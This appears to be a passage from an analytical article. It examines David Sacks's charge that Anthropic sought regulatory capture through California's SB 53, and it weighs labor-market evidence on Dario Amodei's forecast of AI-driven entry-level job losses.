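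Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, defended Anthropic on 20 October as "one of the good guys". He disclosed that his venture capital firm, Greylock, had invested in the company. Sacks called him "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump". Sacks then wrote that the real issue was Anthropic's plan to "backdoor Woke AI" and other rules through Democratic states such as California, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. This mixed up two laws: the "woke AI" argument he had made on the podcast was about Colorado's discrimination law, while the requirements for developers in California's SB 53 concern catastrophes.

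Amodei replied the next day, without naming Sacks, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He listed Anthropic's work for the government, including a $200 million defense agreement, and quoted Vice President JD Vance with approval. He said the company had opposed only one provision of Trump's budget bill, the moratorium on state AI laws, and still preferred a national standard. He cited a study by the conservative Manhattan Institute that had found Claude less politically biased than most of its main competitors. He also said it would make no sense for Anthropic to damage start-ups, because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

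That last argument is weaker than it looks, because a start-up that trains its own large model competes with Anthropic. Anthropic could gain from hindering such companies while helping its customers, the start-ups that build apps on Claude. So it matters which companies SB 53 covers.

### Does SB 53 burden rivals more than Anthropic?

The law uses two thresholds. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The catastrophic risks in question are those of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) has the full text, including the penalties and the protections for whistleblowers. The main duties are these:

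| Duty of a frontier developer | Revenue up to $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of each new model's risk assessments | No | Yes |
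| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Face fines of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

Smaller frontier developers do have some duties under the law, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) pointed out soon after it passed. Amodei was therefore wrong to write that the law exempts any company with revenue below $500 million and so applies only to the very largest. The smaller developers' duties are light, and the state can't fine them for neglecting these duties, though a whistleblower could still sue.

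Few start-ups will reach even the first threshold. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which cost about $140 million for one model at $2 an hour. A start-up that only builds on someone else's model has no duties under SB 53.

Anthropic was well above both thresholds, with revenue running at $7 billion a year in October 2025, so it has the same duties as OpenAI, Google and Meta. It may still gain a little, because it already published a plan and detailed reports of this kind, and a rival that published less would have more work to do. But any advantage would be over other large companies, not the start-ups that Sacks had accused Anthropic of damaging.

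### Was Anthropic "principally responsible"?

Mowshowitz, who is hostile to Sacks, could recall only one state bill that Anthropic had endorsed outright, SB 53. If Sacks's figures are right, that is one law out of 118. California alone enacted more than a dozen AI laws in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). Anthropic announced its support for SB 53 on 8 September, when most states had finished legislating for the year. States had passed AI laws at a similar rate in 2024.

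SB 53 did not start with Anthropic either. The California Legislature (2025) listed three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), Newsom convened experts to draft a policy framework after he vetoed SB 1047, and Wiener's new bill drew on their work. Anthropic played a smaller part. It was the only major AI lab to back the bill, and Amodei said the company had proposed an early version of the revenue threshold.

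Anthropic's record on SB 1047 also counts against the charge. The bill would have required safety testing and exposed developers to lawsuits over catastrophes. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened it, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but never formally endorsed it. A company trying to burden its competitors with regulation would have had good reason to back the stronger version.

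Sacks would have a stronger argument if he pointed to Anthropic's lobbying against the state moratorium. But on 3 October he had said the moratorium failed because Republicans were too angry at big tech companies over censorship to vote for anything that seemed to help them. He had also blamed the flood of bills on a general "imperative to do something on AI", eleven days before he blamed Anthropic.

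### The best case for Sacks

Sacks was right that compliance costs burden smaller companies most. If the full duties of SB 53 cost every large developer a hypothetical $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold, but only 0.07% for Anthropic at its size in October 2025. The gap would grow if many states passed similar laws with different forms and deadlines. SB 53 reduces this problem slightly by letting developers report incidents under an equivalent federal rule, if one ever exists and the state accepts it.

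The thresholds could also change. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update them, and the law's preamble says that models from smaller companies may one day need "additional legislation". This is the best support for Sacks's camel's-nose argument. But the department has instructions to keep the law aimed at the frontier and at "well-resourced" developers, so it could just as well recommend raising the thresholds. Only the legislature can change them. Even if the computing threshold stays the same, more companies will cross it as chips get cheaper.

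Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, accused safety groups of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California, whose rules can affect everyone because most of the leading labs are based there. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at Cambridge, was irritated by Sacks's post but conceded that safety advocates had lobbied and had influenced the Biden administration.

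Anthropic also spends money trying to shape AI law, but its opponents spend more. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* reported that Anthropic spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025. In February 2026, the company gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favor AI regulation. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a group that wants less regulation, with over $100 million in 2025.

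### Does self-interest make the warnings insincere?

Sacks's phrase "fear-mongering" implied that Clark was exaggerating on purpose, but few people who knew him thought so. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon and had no commercial reason to help Anthropic wrote that "it's obvious they are sincere". Albergotti (2025) judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". The boat example is better evidence than either opinion, because it shows that Clark and Amodei were publicly worrying about AI with the wrong goals in 2016, about four years before they left OpenAI and founded Anthropic.

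Sincere people can favor rules that happen to help them. The economist Bruce Yandle called this "bootleggers and Baptists", after the two groups that liked bans on Sunday liquor sales, one for profit and the other on principle. Anthropic could have both motives. The contents of SB 53 are therefore a better guide to Sacks's charge than anyone's motives, and the law does little to protect Anthropic from start-ups.

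Albergotti quoted Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agreed that Anthropic's staff were truly worried but thought this made the company hypocritical, because by building AI it "makes it okay for anybody to build AI". His objection is serious and nearly the opposite of Sacks's, since he wants Anthropic to act more consistently with its own warnings.

### August 2026: "a DMV for AI"

Sacks broadened his charge against Anthropic in May 2026. On the podcast, he compared the company to Standard Oil and said that talk of safety could distract people from a coming monopoly, according to a summary by Shortform (2026). Investor Brad Gerstner replied that it was too early to call the market a monopoly. By August, Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, roughly nine times its level when Sacks first posted.

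That month Gavin Baker, who runs the investment firm Atreides Management, said on All-In that "multiple people I trust" had told him Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Sacks called this hubristic and repeated the charge of regulatory capture. Anthropic's head of communications, Sasha de Marigny, called the story "complete and utter nonsense". Benzinga's *CEO Dario Amodei Pushes Back on Criticism From Critics* reported that when another employee, Sholto Douglas, called it "completely false", Baker thanked him for setting the record straight and said his broader concern was how Amodei talked about risk and regulation. Sacks noted that Amodei hadn't denied the remark himself. However, Baker had only heard about it secondhand and didn't name his sources.

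Amodei answered the broader criticism in a long post on 15 August. He thought the risk of regulatory capture depends on what the rules contain, and that Silicon Valley libertarians were wrong to assume all regulation leads to it. He said Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate power, but blamed the enormous amount of computing it needs. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports his view that releasing models for anyone to download would only shift power to whoever had the most chips. He also supported a body like FINRA, the private organization that regulates American stockbrokers.

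Sacks replied that any such agency would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans wait in line for driver's licenses. He argued that new models would have to queue for testing and approval while China's would not. He also wrote that Amodei thought frontier AI was too powerful to distribute, whereas "we believe it is too powerful to centralize". Kahn was unconvinced. He pointed out that San Francisco heavily regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them, and that China already has stricter rules than America on labeling AI-generated content.

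Sacks's objection is stronger here than it was against SB 53, which did not make companies wait for approval. A regulator that could hold back a model would cause delays, and these would hurt a start-up with one product more than Anthropic. FINRA is also an awkward template for someone accused of regulatory capture, since the brokers it oversees fund it and hold some of its board seats. Amodei's promise to favor smaller competitors would depend on details such as who ran the new body, which companies it covered and whether it could block a release.

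## How the jobs forecast and the rebuttal have fared

Amodei's forecast period runs from late May 2026 to May 2030, so only about six months of it had passed by early December 2026. The fastest version of his forecast has already failed, since unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, the same as when he spoke to Axios. The slower versions could still come true.

Amodei will have been right if, by May 2030, unemployment reaches 10% and half of entry-level office jobs are gone, mainly because of AI rather than an ordinary recession. If employers are still hiring beginners at close to the old rate, he will have been wrong, even though he said only that the job losses "could" happen. No official statistic counts entry-level office jobs, so economists mostly look at workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks.

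The hosts' predictions are harder to test, because Friedberg did not say when there would be "far more jobs". A fair check is whether hiring picks up as AI spreads, including in the occupations that use it most. Palihapitiya's prediction that established companies will have fewer openings for new graduates is the easiest to check.

### The job market as a whole

Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The number of unemployed people would have to grow by roughly 240,000 every month for the rate to reach 10% by May 2030. Unemployment rose faster than that during the financial crisis, so such a rise is possible, but there is no sign of it yet.

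The low rate makes the job market look a bit better than it is. Rainey (2026) noted in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labor force shrank by a million over the year. About 900,000 fewer people were unemployed, but about 120,000 fewer had jobs. Some of those who left had probably retired, and others may have given up looking. If everyone outside the labor force who wants a job were counted as unemployed, the rate would rise to about 7%, still well short of Amodei's range.

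The boom that the hosts expected hasn't arrived either. Employers added an average of 67,000 jobs a month in the year before November, growth of about 0.5%, and then cut 6,000 that month. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the November report "awesomely strong" and thought that employers were running out of people to hire. But wages rose by only 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%, and a shortage of workers would probably have raised pay more. Financial companies, which are in one of the fields Amodei named, have cut 129,000 jobs since his forecast in May 2025, or between 1% and 2% of their jobs.

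Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, tracked the occupational mix, meaning how workers are spread across occupations, for 33 months after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. They reasoned in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* that the share of workers in the most vulnerable occupations should fall if AI were automating jobs at scale, but they found broad stability. According to Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025), the mix was changing much as it did in the early years of the PC and the internet.

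That result is evidence against mass displacement up to the summer of 2025, but it is little evidence either way about beginners. If a bank stops hiring junior analysts but keeps its senior ones, it still employs analysts, so the occupational mix hardly changes.

*Labor market impacts*, published by Anthropic's own economists in March 2026, also found little effect on unemployment. The economists scored occupations by how much of the work people were already using Claude for, giving more weight to tasks that Claude did outright. They used the government's monthly household survey to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers and the 30% who had no exposure. The gap had barely changed since ChatGPT's launch. The economists estimated that they would have noticed a difference of about one percentage point.

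They also calculated that in a catastrophe where employers laid off everyone in the most exposed tenth of the workforce, total unemployment would rise from 4% to 13%. For Amodei's forecast to come true, unemployment would have to rise by roughly that much, and Claude was far from doing the work involved. In computing and mathematical occupations, AI could in theory speed up 94% of the tasks, but Claude covered only 33% in practice.

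### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best evidence for Amodei's forecast is a Stanford study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for many US employers. Their sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by how many of each occupation's tasks a language model could help with.

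Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while in the other three groups it grew by about 10%. The researchers' headline figure is a 19% shortfall. For every 100 young workers in the exposed occupations at the start, there are now 89, and there would be 110 if those occupations had kept pace with the others (89/110 is 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap.

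The affected group is small enough that total employment in the sample still rose by 6%. Of every 1,000 employees in 2022, fewer than 100 were aged 22 to 25, and at most 57 of those worked in exposed occupations. An 11% fall among those 57 removes about six jobs, while the whole workforce grew by about 60 over the same period. Young programmers can therefore face a terrible market even when national employment figures look healthy.

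The gap opened because companies hired fewer young people. They didn't fire more of them, and departures from exposed occupations fell. Palihapitiya had said nearly the same thing in May 2025, and Amodei also expected the losses to begin this way. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them. They are also larger where the work relies on knowledge people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, which fits Palihapitiya's remark that graduates used to be the "autocomplete".

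An 11% fall over three and a half years is far below Amodei's figure of half. The shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. At that pace it would reach about 36% in May 2030, and part of that would reflect growth in other occupations. The trend would have to accelerate for his forecast to come true, and he expects it to.

Unemployment among recent graduates has been less dramatic. The New York Fed put the rate for people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree at about 5.7% at the end of 2025. By the third quarter of 2026 it had fallen to 5.2%, still more than double the rate for all graduates over 25, according to FingerLakes1.com's *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026). Of the recent graduates with jobs, 42.5% were in work that doesn't usually require a degree.

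Robert Fairlie and Jane Wu studied the class of 2026 in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026). They compared unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August with the same months in the previous four years, because the rate is always nearly two points higher in summer, when new graduates start looking for work. They found no significant rise in 2026, either on its own or relative to older graduates and to young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching made the rate almost two points higher, but this broader rate didn't rise significantly in 2026 either.

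These results may be consistent with the Stanford ones, because a graduate who can't get an analyst's job may take one in a shop or go back to school, and then isn't counted as unemployed. Anthropic's economists made the same point about their own data, which showed a 14% drop since 2022 in the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations. That drop was barely statistically significant. Household surveys also include few people in any one age group and occupation, so they could miss a moderate effect.

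### Is AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the decline, but they tested several other explanations. The table compares employment growth for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations with growth for those in the least exposed fifth. It uses firms that ADP has followed since 2018, so the starting figure differs slightly from the 19% shortfall.

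| What the researchers adjusted for | Gap in percentage points | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | ±8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | ±9 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | ±10 |
| All three | −8.0 | ±11 |

Interest rates are an obvious possible explanation for the gap, because they began rising in March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Adjusting for them changes almost nothing, but this test is limited because its measure of sensitivity to rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, whereas the exposed jobs are in offices. The timing is better evidence against this explanation, since the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

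The hosts' favorite explanation was that tech companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. But the gap looks much the same without technology firms or computer occupations. Employment of young people in exposed occupations rose 13 points in 2020 relative to the least exposed, and that gain was gone by late 2022. If the decline had only been a correction for the boom, it should have stopped there, but it continued for another 17 points.

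Education is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and after all three adjustments the remaining 8 points could easily be chance. The pandemic may have left graduates less well prepared, or demand for graduates may have fallen for some other reason. The adjustment may also hide part of AI's effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. The data can't separate these possibilities well, because graduates make up at most 35% of workers in each of the least exposed occupations.

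Unemployment among graduates under 29 averaged 3.7% between 2022 and 2025, up from 3.1% in the three years before the pandemic. Economists at the New York Fed estimate that remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners, explains 64% of the increase, according to The Daily Upside's *Don’t Blame AI for Youth Unemployment*. Fairlie and Wu also found some sign that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was linked to remote work. The remote-work explanation could well be right for the earlier years, when few companies used AI much, but it fits less well with a gap that was still growing in 2026. In the Stanford data, remote work accounts for only a small part of the gap.

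It is also unclear how well ADP's clients represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 in the Census Bureau's much broader American Community Survey. But most of the difference between the two sources is in education, health care and government. In professional, information and financial services, which include most of the fields Amodei named, the two gaps are similar, at 23 and 21 points.

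Other studies also disagree. Frank and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, argued that the decline in these jobs began too early for AI to have started it. A Census Bureau study by Tucker found that hiring of young workers in exposed industries fell right after ChatGPT's release, although the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) cautioned that part of this trend may also predate ChatGPT. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large group of scientists, called the early evidence mixed. One study it cited found that after ChatGPT's release, demand for freelance writing and translation dropped sharply, while demand for machine learning programmers rose by 24%. AI has probably reduced hiring of beginners in some office occupations, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

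### What Amodei and the hosts said as the data came in

Sacks posted on X in August 2025 that predictions of job loss were overhyped. The first version of the Stanford study came out the same month. On 24 October the hosts discussed Amazon's plans for robots. Those plans mostly concern warehouse work, so they matter more to Calacanis's worry about drivers than to a forecast about office jobs. On 19 December the hosts argued against Senator Bernie Sanders, a critic of the AI industry.

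Amodei repeated his warning in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He described AI as a "general labor substitute for humans" that might create a lasting underclass of people with no work or very low pay.

Amodei sounded different on 5 May, when he appeared on stage in New York with Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reported that Amodei brought up the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed in the 19th century that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal, because they made coal cheaper to use. Amodei said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10%", and that this 10% grows to fill the working day and makes people ten times as productive.

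This is essentially Friedberg's argument, and it has the same gap. Everyone keeps their job only if customers want ten times as much of the work.

Amodei qualified his jobs forecast but didn't withdraw it. He said that "AI is moving faster than all these previous technologies" and that the strain might cause a "big disruption". He also supported some form of wage protection and government retraining for people who lost out. Lichtenberg wondered whether new evidence had changed his mind or whether warning about job losses had become too damaging for a company that was fighting the Pentagon in court.

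All-In treated this as a reversal. Its notes for the 29 May episode list a segment called "The Great AI Jobs Debate: Dario and Sam Altman flip their rhetoric" (All-In, 2026). The title was fair to Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had said he was "wrong" to expect AI to wipe out whole categories of jobs, but much less fair to Amodei.

The evidence cited on the show was decent. Recall's *Anthropic's Digital God, Pope vs AI, Job Loss Narrative Flips* (2026), a machine-made summary that rarely names the speakers, lists the Yale study, unemployment of 4.3%, and a 15% rise in job postings for software developers in a year. The rise in postings supports Friedberg's view that cheaper software would create more demand for engineers, though the figure doesn't show how many of the openings were for beginners. Several speakers also accused companies of "AI washing", or blaming AI for layoffs caused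 by bad management. They may often be right, but AI washing doesn't explain the Stanford gap, which comes from a lack of hiring rather than from layoffs.

The panelists disagreed. One speaker still expected massive displacement, because chief executives believed AI would let them do more with fewer people and investors would reward them for it. Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist and that week's guest, thought that innovation would bring prosperity as it had before, but that people who refused to use AI might lose their jobs.

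In June Amodei returned to his bleaker view. He said large and lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*. The same month, Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) said the company was "not seeking job displacement" and argued that growth would come anyway and the difficult part would be sharing the gains from AI widely.

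Palihapitiya told Axios that month that talk of a job apocalypse made an "incredible headline" but ignored history, because new technology had always let people do more things in a day. He guessed that "35 things now goes to 300 things over the next thousand years". He may be right, but a thousand-year trend is little help in judging a five-year forecast. When his interviewer, Dan Primack, worried that his 15-year-old daughter's generation would struggle to find stable work, Palihapitiya asked whether he thought she would end up "a ward of the state". Palihapitiya's narrower 2025 prediction of a tough market for new graduates has held up better than anything else the hosts said about jobs.

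Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, cast doubt on Amodei's forecast. In a long post on X in July, he wrote that AI had not significantly affected the US labor market, although hiring of young people in exposed occupations had softened. He also wrote that no occupation in the government's database had all its tasks handled by Claude, and that people with more expertise got better results from it. "I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now," he wrote, or at least not because of AI. Anthropic probably would not have let him publish this if its main aim had been to frighten people about jobs.

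McCrory conceded that the outlook would change if AI began to automate innovation. His prediction can be checked in July 2027, nearly three years before the period covered by Amodei's forecast ends.

The All-In episode of 21 August 2026 included the claim that no evidence of AI job losses had appeared. Nine days earlier, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) had summarized their new results in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. Their finding of no widespread displacement supports the claim, but the employment gap they found for young workers is evidence against it.
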